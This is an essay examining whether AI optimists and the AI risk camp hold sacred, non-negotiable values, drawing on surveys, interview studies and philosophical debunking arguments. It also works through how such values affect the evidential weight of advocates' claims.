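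These opponents are a different group from the AI risk camp. Few people expect AI art or romantic chatbots to kill anyone, and someone may refuse to use a chatbot without ever having thought about extinction. Many signers of "Pacing the Frontier" build AI for a living. The preprint is good evidence that some ordinary opposition to AI is moral, but poor evidence of how absolute the AI risk camp's views are.

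### How literally to take an absolute answer

The method comes from research on genetically modified food. *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, by Scott, Inbar and Rozin, found that 64 per cent of a representative American sample opposed such food, and that 71 per cent of those opponents (45 per cent of the whole sample) wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. In the same researchers' later survey of 1,599 people in the United States, France and Germany, *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, 87 per cent of German opponents and 93 per cent of French opponents took the same position.

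I doubt this test for absolute opposition does much to separate absolute opponents of genetically engineered food from people who merely oppose it strongly, because 93 per cent of French opponents pass it. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) showed the wording in a talk on this research. People chose between not opposing genetic engineering and agreeing that it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Someone who believes the food is dangerous and useless will probably tick the second answer without imagining any great benefits.

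Two replies to the original study made this objection. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* argues that people oppose the food because they think it unsafe and of doubtful value, which is an ordinary judgement about consequences. *No Absolutism Here* (2016), by Gray and Schein, calls the finding "empty absolutism", meaning absolutism that exists only in answers to hypothetical questions. They calculated that among the supposed absolutists, perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in moral judgements as disgust did. Scott, Inbar and Rozin disputed the calculation, but the general point is consistent with Baron and Leshner's finding that many people drop an absolute answer after trying to think of a benefit large enough to justify an exception.

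Opponents who give absolute answers may also be open to moral arguments. According to the title of a 2019 talk by Inbar and colleagues, opposition to genetically modified food responds specifically to moral counterarguments. A person who thinks modified crops are wrong might not care about a safety study but listen to an argument about feeding children.

### Asking supporters the same thing

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports results on consequence insensitivity for opponents of AI, but gives no figure for how many supporters would still support AI if it proved harmful. One version of its abstract mentions supporters, but only to compare the reasons the two sides give. The study therefore cannot show which side is more absolute in its views, or that supporters are more reasonable.

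*Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023) tested for absolutist views among both supporters and opponents of genetically engineered food. It surveyed 636 people representative of the German population. Opponents saw three absolute statements, and supporters saw the same three reversed. For example, opponents considered whether genetic engineering of food plants should be prohibited however great the benefits and small the risks, and supporters considered whether it should be allowed however great the risks and small the benefits. The numbers below show how many of the three statements people agreed with on average.

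| Strength of view | Opponents | Average agreed with | Supporters | Average agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 203 | 1.97 | 103 | 1.44 |
| Medium | 131 | 2.39 | 35 | 1.37 |
| Strong | 150 | 2.65 | 14 | 1.43 |
| All | 484 | 2.29 | 152 | 1.42 |

Opponents were more absolute than supporters at every strength of view, so stronger feeling doesn't fully explain the difference. They were also less willing to sacrifice one person to save five in the trolley problem (67 per cent, against 79 per cent of supporters). But supporters agreed with nearly half of the absolute statements on average. A substantial number of people apparently support a technology and say their support does not depend on its results.

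The two sets of statements are less symmetrical than they look. Opponents who agree give up a benefit, while supporters who agree accept a harm, and either could be very large. Most people find causing harm worse than failing to do good, a tendency known as omission bias, which Jauernig and colleagues mention. Some supporters may have rejected the statement for that reason, though they would be just as stubborn as opponents about anything less drastic.

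The supporters were also a weak match for accelerationists. The survey had no neutral option, so the 103 moderate supporters included people who only leaned that way, and the 14 strong supporters are too few to tell us much. Supporters did not have to belong to a movement that celebrates genetic engineering. The staff of a campaign for genetically modified crops would be a fairer comparison for Andreessen or Stallman.

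Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* reports a poll of 1,000 American adults in February and March 2025, which used a seven-point scale from extremely immoral to extremely moral. In the poll, 36 per cent rated AI more immoral than moral, 25 per cent more moral than immoral, and 39 per cent neither. Eight per cent called it extremely immoral and 5 per cent extremely moral. Relative to the size of each side, extreme ratings were almost equally common, at about 23 per cent of those who thought AI immoral and 19 per cent of those who thought it moral.

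That is only rough evidence. Verasight asked how moral AI is, which people could take to be about how AI systems behave, how companies use them or whether building them is right. Someone who chose "extremely moral" may have meant only that a chatbot was polite. The question also didn't mention giving anything up, so at most it measured moral conviction, not whether people hold AI as a sacred value.

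### Which uses of AI people accept

If most people judged AI by a fixed moral feeling, the risks and benefits of a particular use would matter little to them. *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much they matter by surveying 589 Americans about 100 ways to use or treat AI. Each person saw 12 at random, marked whether each was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability, and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Average ratings ran from 1.31 for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

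The five qualities together predicted 91.4 per cent of the variation in these averages, and Eriksson and colleagues report that risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6 per cent. Most of the differences between uses therefore match the consequences people expect, as they would under ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. The other 22 points come from the other three qualities, which are closer to moral rules. For example, 97 per cent of people ticked "unnatural" for a romantic relationship with an AI robot.

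People ticked the qualities just before they gave their verdict, so someone who disliked a use may have ticked every bad quality on the list. The researchers therefore averaged the perceptions of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it, so that dislike of a use could not drive the result. The qualities still predicted 46.6 per cent. The influence of risk and benefit is large, though probably below the headline figure.

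This is consistent with the finding that many opponents are absolute, because averages hide individual differences. If one person in ten rejects a use on principle and the other nine weigh its risks and benefits, the average rating will still follow those risks and benefits. The studies also differ in that Eriksson and colleagues explain why the public accepts some uses more than others, whereas Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues looked at whether the same people object across different uses.

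People who accepted a use of AI and people who rejected it largely agreed about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69), but they barely agreed about which ones benefited anybody (0.20). If the same is true of the wider dispute between AI optimists and their critics, the two sides may disagree less about AI's dangers than about whether it will do much good.

People with more experience of AI also found it more acceptable, though the correlation was modest, at 0.22. Eriksson and colleagues think that using AI improves people's opinion of it, but people may also use AI more because they already like it. If experience does improve opinions, it would explain some of the confidence of software developers, who use AI all day, without appeal to sacred values.

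### Denying that there is a trade-off

Surveys make people choose from a few fixed answers, but in an interview they can reject the question, as some AI professionals did. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) held 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 44 people who worked with AI. They recruited through events on LinkedIn, and only 16 per cent of the participants were researchers. The rest were mostly managers, data scientists, software engineers and entrepreneurs.

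The interviewer asked participants whether they saw trade-offs between the goals they believed in. Most found the question difficult. They mentioned trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, and between personalised services and privacy. But some denied there were any, or talked only about how their goals supported one another, even after follow-up questions. One participant, Davood, said there was no trade-off between building AI ethically and making money, because nobody would use a model they couldn't trust. Another, Melissa, rejected the interviewer's word "sacrifice" and preferred to talk about which priorities were more urgent.

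Denying that a trade-off exists is different from refusing to make it. Davood's answer is a claim about the market, and it would be false if an untrustworthy model sold well. A person who holds a value sacred may agree that it conflicts with money and still say that no sum would be enough. The two positions can sound identical in a manifesto. Andreessen denies a trade-off when he writes that he sees no conflict between technology and the natural environment, but this leaves open what he would do if there were one.

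Denying that openness and safety ever conflict can protect a value that someone would not give up, because it spares them a painful or shameful choice between the two. One way to tell whether a denial is protective is to present a clear case of conflict. Someone who sincerely believed there was none should admit that this case is an exception, or at least find it interesting. Someone protecting a value would be more likely to give one new reason after another why the conflict isn't real.

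Some of the professionals would not discuss the moral question. Richard said in 2021 that he already had his ethics "covered" and saw no reason to go over them again. He also said that the most ethical thing people could do was to perpetuate fully sentient intelligence, which is close to Verdon's position. Sergio said in 2023 that he switched off when he heard words like "catastrophic". People who did talk about morality mostly dwelt on the benefits or the risks, seldom both. Yet Erik blocked a government project to automate decisions about university scholarships, which his own company had been offered, because he thought it was a very bad idea.

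These interviews can't show how common any of this is. Anthis and colleagues did not seek a representative sample, and one researcher coded all the interviews. The interviewees mostly discussed trade-offs involving fairness, privacy and profit, so their answers are better evidence of how AI professionals talk about trade-offs than of how accelerationists would choose between speed and safety.

### Progress as a comfort

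Some people may hold on to the idea of progress because it comforts them. The Dutch psychologist Bastiaan Rutjens and colleagues reported in 2010 that feeling a loss of control strengthened people's belief in human progress. In a 2013 study by Miguel Farias and colleagues, 52 rowers about to race expressed more belief in science than 48 about to train. In a second experiment with 60 people, those who had written about their own death expressed more belief in science than those who had written about dental pain.

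These studies are thin evidence that belief in progress does for some secular people a little of what religion does for others. The researchers could not randomly assign rowers to race or train that day, and rowers who compete may differ from those who train. The second experiment relied on making people think about death, a technique that has since fared badly. Many Labs 4, a replication project in which 21 laboratories tested about 2,200 people, found no sign that thinking about death made people defend their view of the world more strongly. It did not test belief in science, but it makes the second experiment's result, which came from 60 people, harder to trust.

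Even a solid effect would not show that progress is sacred. People could take comfort in progress as they do in savings, and still give some of it up when they had to. If progress is a comfort, belief in AI should be stronger when people are ill, frightened or short of money, and weaker when they feel safe. People who hold progress sacred should refuse to trade it away whether or not they feel safe.

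### A fair test of both camps

None of these researchers offered the same trade to AI optimists and the AI risk camp. Such a test would have to start with activists, because only about 48 of Verasight's 1,000 participants called AI extremely moral, and most of them were probably not accelerationists. Researchers would do better to recruit at the movements' own meetings and on their mailing lists, and to look for equally committed people in the AI risk camp. If half of one camp and 70 per cent of the other treated their values as absolute, a study would need about 90 people from each camp to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the figures were 50 and 60 per cent, it would need nearly 400 from each.

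The questions should ask both sides for the same kind of sacrifice, such as lives, which the questions about food did not. The researchers could ask accelerationists to suppose that a one-year pause would cause a million deaths by delaying cures, and then ask how many lives it would have to save before they supported it. They could ask the AI risk camp to suppose that the pause would save a million lives, and then ask how many deaths it would have to cause before they opposed it. Someone who counted all lives equally would answer "about a million" to either question. An accelerationist who answered three million would be leaning towards speed, but would still be weighing lives saved against lives lost. Only "no number" would be an absolute answer, and the researchers should ask again in different words before believing it.

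A second version would test which value people were protecting. Half the participants would read about a pause that governments enforce, and half about one that the companies agree among themselves, with the same number of lives at stake. If accelerationists accepted the companies' pause but rejected the governments', they would be defending freedom from the state rather than progress. Open-source advocates could answer similar questions about delaying the release of a model's weights, and right-to-compute campaigners about a duty to report large computing clusters.

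Researchers should test moral conviction with real money, because people don't have to act on hypothetical answers. Jauernig and colleagues asked people whether they would give five euros to a campaign on their own side, and 35 per cent of opponents and 24 per cent of supporters said they would, but nobody had to pay. Timothy Ryan's method of offering people cash to let a donation go to the other side is better, though fifty dollars would matter little to a venture capitalist. Researchers could instead give the reward to the participant's own cause. For every dollar they gave to a group on the other side, they would give ten to a group the participant chose, and they could raise that to a hundred if the participant refused. Someone who was weighing results would eventually accept, since their own cause would gain more than the other side. Refusing a hundred to one would be good evidence of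 a sacred value, unless the person thought the other side used its money a hundred times more effectively.

The peace deal experiments could next be adapted to AI. A third of each camp would read a plain compromise, another third the same compromise with a large benefit added, and the last third the compromise with a concession from the other side. For AI optimists, the compromise might be mandatory safety tests before anyone releases a powerful open model. The benefit might be a billion dollars a year of public computing for open-source projects, and the concession a public statement by leading members of the AI risk camp that fear of concentrated power is reasonable. For the AI risk camp, the compromise might let the largest training runs go ahead under inspection. The benefit might be a billion dollars a year for safety research, and the concession a public statement by accelerationists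 that extinction is a serious possibility. If the money made people in either camp angrier and the concession calmed them, it would be hard to explain their position as a calculation of benefits and harms.

Finally, the researchers could test how both camps respond to evidence. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a research review, reports that people are less willing to look for information that might correct them once they see an issue as strongly moral. The researchers could let participants choose between articles for and against their view, and count who reads only one side. They could also ask each person, before showing a new result, what likelihood ratio they would give it, and then check whether their estimate of the danger moved to match. Someone who gave it a ratio of four and didn't change their estimate would be ignoring evidence they had just accepted.

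Activists would guess the purpose of such a study, and each side would want to look like the reasonable one, so some would pretend to be flexible about lives in a hypothetical pause. That is another reason to rely mainly on the donations, where pretending would mean sending real money to their opponents.

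## Does a sacred value discredit the beliefs that go with it, and equally in both camps?

Suppose Dana, who campaigns for open weights, takes the donation test and refuses even a hundred to one, however the researchers word the offer. Openness is probably sacred to her. Dana also believes that publishing a new model's weights will not lead to a major cyberattack. Her critics may say she believes this only because openness is sacred to her.

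Philosophers call a reply of this kind a debunking argument. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds the same pattern in disputes about religion, morality, colour, mathematics and much else. Someone explains why people hold a belief and concludes that the belief is in poor standing. Against Dana, the argument has three steps:

1. Dana believes that the release is safe because openness is sacred to her.
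2. Beliefs that people hold because of a sacred value do not track the truth, so people would hold them whether or not they were true.
3. Therefore Dana's belief lacks support.

### What causes a belief and what supports it

Critics seldom know enough about someone like Dana to be sure why she believes what she does. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, describes a man who thinks his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory caused the belief, but it is also a good reason for it. Dana might similarly say she trusts open models because Hugging Face's investigators needed one to deal with an intrusion. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that if people sometimes recognise good moral reasons, an explanation of their moral beliefs that mentions only evolution and psychology is incomplete, as it would be for their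 beliefs about arithmetic.

The belief may also have come before the sacred value. Sloman uses himself as an example. He thinks manufacturers should soon make only electric cars, and he would not let voters stop this. He started from the belief that people must limit climate change, and his support for cutting fossil fuels later hardened until he no longer considered the other material consequences of doing so. It would be silly to dismiss climate science because Sloman now holds a sacred value derived from it. Dana may likewise have watched open software work well for twenty years before she became unwilling to bargain over it.

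Critics could test whether a sacred value sustains an AI optimist's belief that a release is safe by removing her reasons one at a time, as Tetlock did with opponents of organ markets. If she still thought the release was safe after accepting that all her reasons were wrong, they would have a good case.

### When an influence is a reason for doubt

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that Oxford students tended to accept a distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is, while Harvard students tended to reject it, though they knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and he was disturbed that he apparently did so because he had gone to Oxford.

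In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), Vavova uses Cohen's case to ask when such a discovery should shake a belief. She calls an influence irrelevant if it helped produce a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Nearly every belief has an influence like this in its history, so people who gave up all such beliefs would have hardly any left. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that someone with good reasons for a belief could consider the upbringing that led to it lucky. Vavova answers that a person who learns that a hypnotist made him believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, however sure he feels.

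She then imagines an experiment. A woman watches a video, reads some data on whether pets comfort chronically ill old people, and finds the data overwhelmingly in favor. The experimenters then write to tell her that half of the participants, they can't say which half, saw a video with hidden cues that made them misread the data. She can't dismiss the letter by replying that pets obviously help and that she was lucky to see it, because the cues would have made it seem obvious anyway. The experimenters could conceivably have been misled by someone else's hidden cues, but they have no evidence that they were, while the woman knows that her chance of having been misled is about one in two.

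Vavova concludes from this that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. They must judge this without relying on the belief itself or on the arguments that led them to it. Dana therefore can't defend her judgement by saying that open release is safe and that she has noticed this. She has to ask how often people who would not give up openness at any price turn out to be wrong about its dangers. If she found that such people had repeatedly called harmful releases harmless, she should become less confident.

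Some critics go further and would make Dana prove, from independent premises, that her commitment has not warped her judgement. Vavova rejects that demand because nobody could meet it. People can't independently prove that their whole experience isn't an illusion either, so requiring such proof would leave everyone unable to believe anything. It would also discredit Dana's critics, who have strong values of their own and can't prove that these haven't warped their judgement.

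Vavova accepts an awkward result of her rule. If all of a complete fanatic's beliefs rested on a single conviction, setting it aside would leave them with nothing to judge by, so the rule would require nothing of them. This matters little in practice, because real advocates know plenty that does not depend on openness or progress, such as how often software companies underestimate their security problems.

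Dana's evidence is probably weaker than the woman's letter, since nobody has told Dana that she has an even chance of having misread the data. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* describes "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi thinks people in that position still have a practical reason to do something about it. Dana could read the best case against open release, or ask a security researcher with no stake in the matter to look for flaws in her reasoning.

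### Do sacred values harm judgement?

How much Dana has to worry about depends partly on how sacred values generally affect people's judgement of facts. Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) review research on this in *The Problem with Morality* and conclude that people tend to reject evidence that conflicts with their moral values, or reinterpret it until it fits. They point out that 98 per cent of scientists but only 38 per cent of evangelical Protestants in America accept that humans evolved, though religious doctrine or distrust of scientists could also explain that gap. They also cite researchers who, they say, played down differences between men and women because the differences seemed to threaten equality, which would suggest that experts are prone to this too.

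This research is mostly about facts that threaten a value. Dana's value gives her a motive to misjudge whether open release is safe, but much less motive to misjudge how fast chips are getting cheaper. So a sacred value is a better reason to doubt a belief when that belief implies the value involves no trade-off.

Sloman describes an experiment by the political scientist Morgan Marietta in which undergraduates read arguments about issues such as gay marriage and gun ownership, some appealing to absolute principles and others to consequences. The appeals to principle did not change the students' opinions, but made them more likely to say that the issue was too important for ordinary democratic politics. Appeals to sacred values may therefore do more to end a discussion than to change what people think. But the students gave opinions about policies, so the experiment did not test how accurately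 they judged facts.

*Sacred values of future AIs* summarises the economist Robin Hanson's theory of why sacred values would make whole groups bad at judging. People think about distant things in broad, idealised terms and about nearby things in detail. If one member of a group is ill, she sees her treatment close up while the healthy members see it from afar, so they may disagree about it. A group that wants to unite around medicine can avoid the disagreement if everyone, including the patient, looks at it from afar. But then they stop measuring and comparing, even though people normally measure and compare things that matter. Hanson's favourite example is American medicine, which takes 18 per cent of national output, although people who received more care in randomised trials were, by his account, no healthier.

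The theory is speculative. Americans also spend a lot on medicine because insurers pay most of the bill, and Hanson lists 62 features that tend to go with sacredness, so almost anything people cherish will match some of them. But the theory does suggest checking whether an advocate talks about "openness" only in general or distinguishes between a model that drafts emails and one that can turn a browser bug into a working attack. On Hanson's theory, the first advocate sees openness from afar and the second sees it close up, which is a reason to worry about the first one's judgement even if both would refuse the same sum of money.

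### If the debunking works, what does it discredit?

Even if openness had caused Dana's belief and made her a poor judge, the belief could still be true. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* illustrates it with the suggestion that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had an agonising skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Kahane writes that it would be absurd to think this diagnosis refuted Marx. Anyone who wants to reject Marx's claims has to find something wrong with his reasons.

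Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, consider the same problem for belief in God. They distinguish a process that produces beliefs regardless of whether they are true from one that reliably produces false beliefs. If Dana would call the release safe whether or not it was, her saying so gives a listener no evidence either way. Her claim would be evidence of danger if she were reliably wrong, but nobody has shown that devotion to openness makes people reliably wrong. A critic who has discredited Dana's judgment therefore still needs evidence that the release is dangerous.

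Dana's moral view that developers owe every user openness is harder to debunk than her forecast. Kahane argues that debunking a value presupposes that there are objective truths about values. If there are none, it is pointless to complain that Dana's value fails to track them. If there are, the same objection applies to her critic's concern for victims of cyberattacks, which evolution and upbringing also shaped. Kahane warns that philosophers cannot consistently use such origins against a few chosen moral beliefs while also accepting Richard Joyce and Sharon Street's argument that evolution undermines them all.

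The difference between moral claims and forecasts matters most for right-to-compute campaigners, because much of what they say is about what government should be allowed to do to people. Someone who thinks a citizen has a right to own a powerful computer can be wrong, but showing that requires an argument about rights. Their claims that regulation will drive investors out of a state or that home servers will soon need a permit are forecasts, and an attachment to freedom could distort those.

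A person's arguments are also harder to discredit than her word. Stallman's objection that a torturing state's courts will not enforce a licence against torture is equally good whoever makes it, because readers can check the reasoning themselves. But a committed writer may leave out evidence. If ten studies exist and six find harm, an advocate can describe the other four accurately and still mislead her readers. Looking for the omitted studies takes more work than questioning her motives, but it is more useful.

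### How much is an advocate's word worth?

Most people can't check whether a model is safe to publish, so they rely on what others tell them. It matters to them whether an advocate would have said the same thing regardless of the facts.

Suppose that advocates who weigh the evidence say "open release is safe" 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 30 per cent of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio of their word is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7. Advocates for whom openness is sacred say it every time. If a share *s* of advocates are of this kind, and a listener can't tell which kind he is hearing, the ratio becomes

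(0.8 × (1 − *s*) + *s*) ÷ (0.3 × (1 − *s*) + *s*).

The last column below assumes that the listener thought beforehand that open release was as likely to be safe as not.

| Share for whom openness is sacred | Chance of hearing "safe" if true | Chance of hearing "safe" if false | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 73% |
| One in ten | 82% | 37% | 2.2 | 69% |
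| Half | 90% | 65% | 1.4 | 58% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

A few sacred believers noticeably reduce the credibility of all the other advocates, because a listener cannot tell them apart. But if only half of the advocates are sacred believers, an advocate's word is still some evidence. Five advocates who had reached their views separately would together provide a likelihood ratio of about 5, compared with 135 if none of them held openness sacred. The signatories of a joint letter have usually talked to each other and read the same draft, so a listener should count them as far fewer independent advocates than there are signatures.

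The arithmetic changes when an advocate says that a release is unsafe. Sacred believers never say this, so anyone who does must be weighing the evidence. Advocates who weigh the evidence call a release unsafe 70 per cent of the time when it is and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. The warning is therefore 3.5 times as likely when the release is unsafe, however many sacred believers there are, as long as some advocates are not. That makes Lambert's admission in October that he was nervous about open models more informative than his earlier confidence. It also suggests that a movement makes its assurances less believable when it drives out its doubters.

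The same reasoning applies to the AI risk camp. Every number in the table stays the same if the claim is "AI is dangerous" instead of "open release is safe" and the people making it are members of that camp instead of open-weights advocates. If someone would predict catastrophe whatever researchers discovered, their prediction gives a listener no information. The percentages in the table are invented. Nobody has measured the share of sacred believers in either camp, because the surveys of moral conviction about AI sampled the general public.

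### Should some things never be for sale?

Most people would think badly of someone with no sacred values, though this section has so far treated them as a defect. Sloman considers sacred values dangerous but concedes that a good citizen needs some, such as avoiding harm to others. Tetlock and colleagues, quoted in Econlib (2019), say rigidity "can be commendable" when people defend a sacred value, because it reaffirms their place in a shared moral order. Their remark describes what rigidity does for a community, but doesn't settle whether the community is right.

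A better defence of rigidity is that a judge who never considers bribes can't be talked into taking one. If he would take a large enough bribe, he has to consider every offer, and sooner or later somebody will offer a good reason along with the money. Refusing every bribe gives the wrong answer in the rare case where taking the money would do more good than harm, but people are bad at recognising that case when they are the ones who would get paid.

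Many people hold an absolute rule of this kind about AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures it with three statements, one of which is that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The statements are meant to capture opposition that doesn't depend on results, such as how well the weapons protect civilians. Some people who agree with them may instead be worried that the weapons will make mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that they would need other questions to find out. But someone who would object even to a perfectly accurate weapon is not obviously irrational, because he may think that a person who kills should have to answer for it.

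He can also hold this view without deceiving himself about facts. He can say he would never let a machine decide to kill, and accept that this might sometimes lead to more deaths than it prevents. Dana could likewise say that she will never support withholding weights, and that some release will probably lead to an attack one day. That would be hard to defend in public, but it would leave the debunking argument with no forecast to discredit.

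An absolute rule about one's own acts is also easier to defend than an absolute goal. A developer can always keep a rule against controlling users by not controlling them. "Technology must advance as fast as possible" is a goal, and someone who gave it infinite weight would have to sacrifice everything else for the smallest gain in speed. The AI risk camp also has both kinds of value. "Do not build a machine that might kill everyone" is a rule that a company can keep by building something else. "Reduce the risk of extinction, whatever it takes" is a goal that could seem to justify a police state, or worse, for a reduction too small to measure.

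In 2026 psychologists argued about whether absolute opposition to AI is reasonable. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, whose preprint found that most opponents of AI say its benefits would make no difference to them, first made the complaint in the title of her essay for the general public, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026). Introducing it, her supervisor Michael Inzlicht wrote that people sometimes refuse to examine their opinions about AI, which he called "normal technology". The natural reply is that refusing on principle is a reasonable moral position. In a sequel that August, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that it could be, but asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how moral convictions form.

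The answer probably differs from one use of AI to another. Letting a machine decide whom to kill is a single act that someone can rule out, but "AI" also covers translation, tumour detection and poetry, and it is hard to see what one principle could forbid them all. Inzlicht's phrase is less convincing, because calling AI normal is itself a forecast, which both accelerationists and the AI risk camp reject.

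Pope Leo XIV holds sacred values in the religious sense, but he does not treat AI as forbidden. The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?* discusses his 2026 encyclical on AI, *Magnifica humanitas*, in which he denies both that AI is "inherently evil" and that it can be morally neutral. He favours open intellectual property structures so that the power of AI does not end up with a tiny group of very rich people. Many open-source advocates support the same policy, but he values openness as a way to protect people and could presumably give it up if it stopped protecting them.

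### The charge against the AI risk camp

Optimists accuse the AI risk camp of being a religion in disguise. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, the man charged with the attack had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited the influence of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Andreessen wrote the same day that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear responsibility for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of the murderer Charles Manson. More generally, optimists say that members of the risk camp give human survival infinite weight, so that no benefit of AI could ever justify the risk. They also say that members defer to a few prophets and predict a doom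 that always lies in the future, so events can never disprove it.

The attack is poor evidence for the charge. The suspect's parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness, and AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned what he allegedly did. Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction". The charge of infinite weight is more serious, and it is true of anyone who would reject AI at any risk above zero. But Bostrom, who did much to start the worry, has published the conditions under which he would launch superintelligence, and the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools to slow down, not a permanent ban.

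Émile Torres, a philosopher and former transhumanist who now opposes the movement, extends the charge to both camps. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of seven futurist movements, including effective altruism and the rationalist community around Yudkowsky. Torres calls this group a "secular religion" and includes accelerationists in it. On this view, both camps hope for immortality and a civilisation spread across the galaxy, but they disagree about whether humanity is ready.

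Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls the grouping "highly polemical" and says it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it to be able to kill everyone or make everyone immortal. Even if Torres is right, the shared faith can't help anyone choose between the camps, because a religion that leads some people to predict paradise and others to predict extinction doesn't explain why a person predicts one rather than the other. Torres can use it to raise doubts about both camps, but Andreessen, whom Torres places within the same faith, can't use it against only one.

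### Are the camps equally affected?

The same formula measures how much an advocate's word counts as evidence in both camps, but the numbers that go into it might differ. If openness were sacred to 20 per cent of open-source advocates, their word would have a likelihood ratio of 1.9. If the danger of AI were beyond question for 60 per cent of the AI risk camp, their word would have a ratio of 1.3. If the percentages were swapped, the ratios would be too. People in each camp are quick to estimate the other's share, usually from its angriest members.

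Money affects the formula in the same way as sacredness, because a paid advocate may also say the same thing whatever the facts. Suppose 20 per cent of each camp are sacred believers, and another 30 per cent of the optimists would say whatever suited their employer. The ratio then falls to 1.4 for the optimists but stays at 1.9 for the AI risk camp. Much more money depends on AI going ahead than on its slowing down, but staff at safety organisations depend on donors who worry about AI, and Anthropic's critics think it would profit from the rules it supports. Business interest is easier to detect than sacred belief, because companies tend to change their views when their incentives change, as Meta did over open release.

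The two camps also fear different mistakes. Someone who thinks that missing a real catastrophe is far worse than raising a false alarm will sensibly raise the alarm on slight evidence. Suppose she calls a model dangerous 95 per cent of the time when it is and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't. Her warning then raises the odds of danger by a factor of only about 1.6. She calls a model safe 40 per cent of the time when it is and 5 per cent of the time when it isn't, so her reassurance raises the odds that it is safe eightfold. An optimist who believes that more people die with every month of delay might require strong evidence before giving a warning, and then his warnings would be stronger evidence than his reassurances.

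The harm a mistake would cause matters even more when deciding what to do. A 1 per cent chance that everyone dies may justify precautions that a 1 per cent chance of a large theft would not. This is a good reason to take the AI risk camp's warnings seriously even when they are probably wrong, but it isn't evidence that they are right. People who treat it as evidence make the camp easier to dismiss.

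Independent evidence reduces the need to trust anybody. Because the American and British governments have tested Chinese open models, nobody has to take Anthropic's or Nvidia's word on whether such models can carry out attacks. No test supports the boldest forecasts on either side, that AI will cure most diseases or that it will kill everyone, so anyone who accepts one still depends heavily on the forecasters' judgement. If the forecasters have sacred values, those values do the most harm on questions like these.

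How easily a claim can be checked matters for the same reason. "No open model will shut down a power grid in 2027" will be true or false within thirteen months. "Open models help defenders more than attackers" would take years of measurement to test. No evidence could disprove Andreessen's belief that more technology can solve any material problem. The claim that superintelligent AI would kill everyone could be disproved only if somebody built it and people survived. People who hold these values sacred can keep the last two beliefs as long as they like, but they would have to abandon or reinterpret the first if an open model shut down a grid that year.

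Optimists can use this to argue that they are less affected. Many of them build products, and customers, rivals and attackers quickly expose their mistakes. Their opponents' central forecast has never been tested, and its believers often live among people who think as they do. Brennan describes regularly going to parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct, which must make it hard to change one's mind about either half.

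The argument is good for ordinary claims about products but much weaker for rare disasters, because a hundred harmless releases are evidence that the next one will be harmless only if it is similar. Customers also punish a company when its model works badly for them, but they may never notice that a model helps criminals. The guests at the parties evidently still talk to people they consider a threat to the species, so they hear the opposing case more often than most people do.

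The AI risk camp can reply that its sacred value should bias it against its own forecast. If openness is sacred to Dana, she has a motive to believe that it is safe. But someone who holds human life sacred has no obvious motive to believe that everyone is about to die. He would rather hear that AI is harmless, so any wishful thinking should make him too optimistic. Many in this camp also had great hopes for the technology. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that people should help to bring about the singularity, the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, but he later warned against it. A warning that goes against the speaker's own hopes deserves extra weight, as Dana's would if she called a release dangerous.

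This is the best argument that the two camps differ, but it has limits. Moral conviction can make people exaggerate a danger as well as deny one. Kovacheff and colleagues discuss moral opposition to vaccines and genetically modified food, whose opponents commonly believe they are more harmful than the evidence shows. Someone who has warned about AI for twenty years may also have built a career, a reputation and most of his friendships on the warning. The cause can then become sacred to him, and he may not welcome good news about AI. Yudkowsky's change of mind was therefore strong evidence about his judgement at the time, but each repeated warning since has added much less.

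People have changed their minds in the other direction too. Bostrom now sees a case for moving quickly, though he did much to make that case unpopular, and Scott Alexander has dropped his objection to open-source AI while still fearing extinction. By the same reasoning, their new views deserve extra weight, because each said something his own side did not want to hear.
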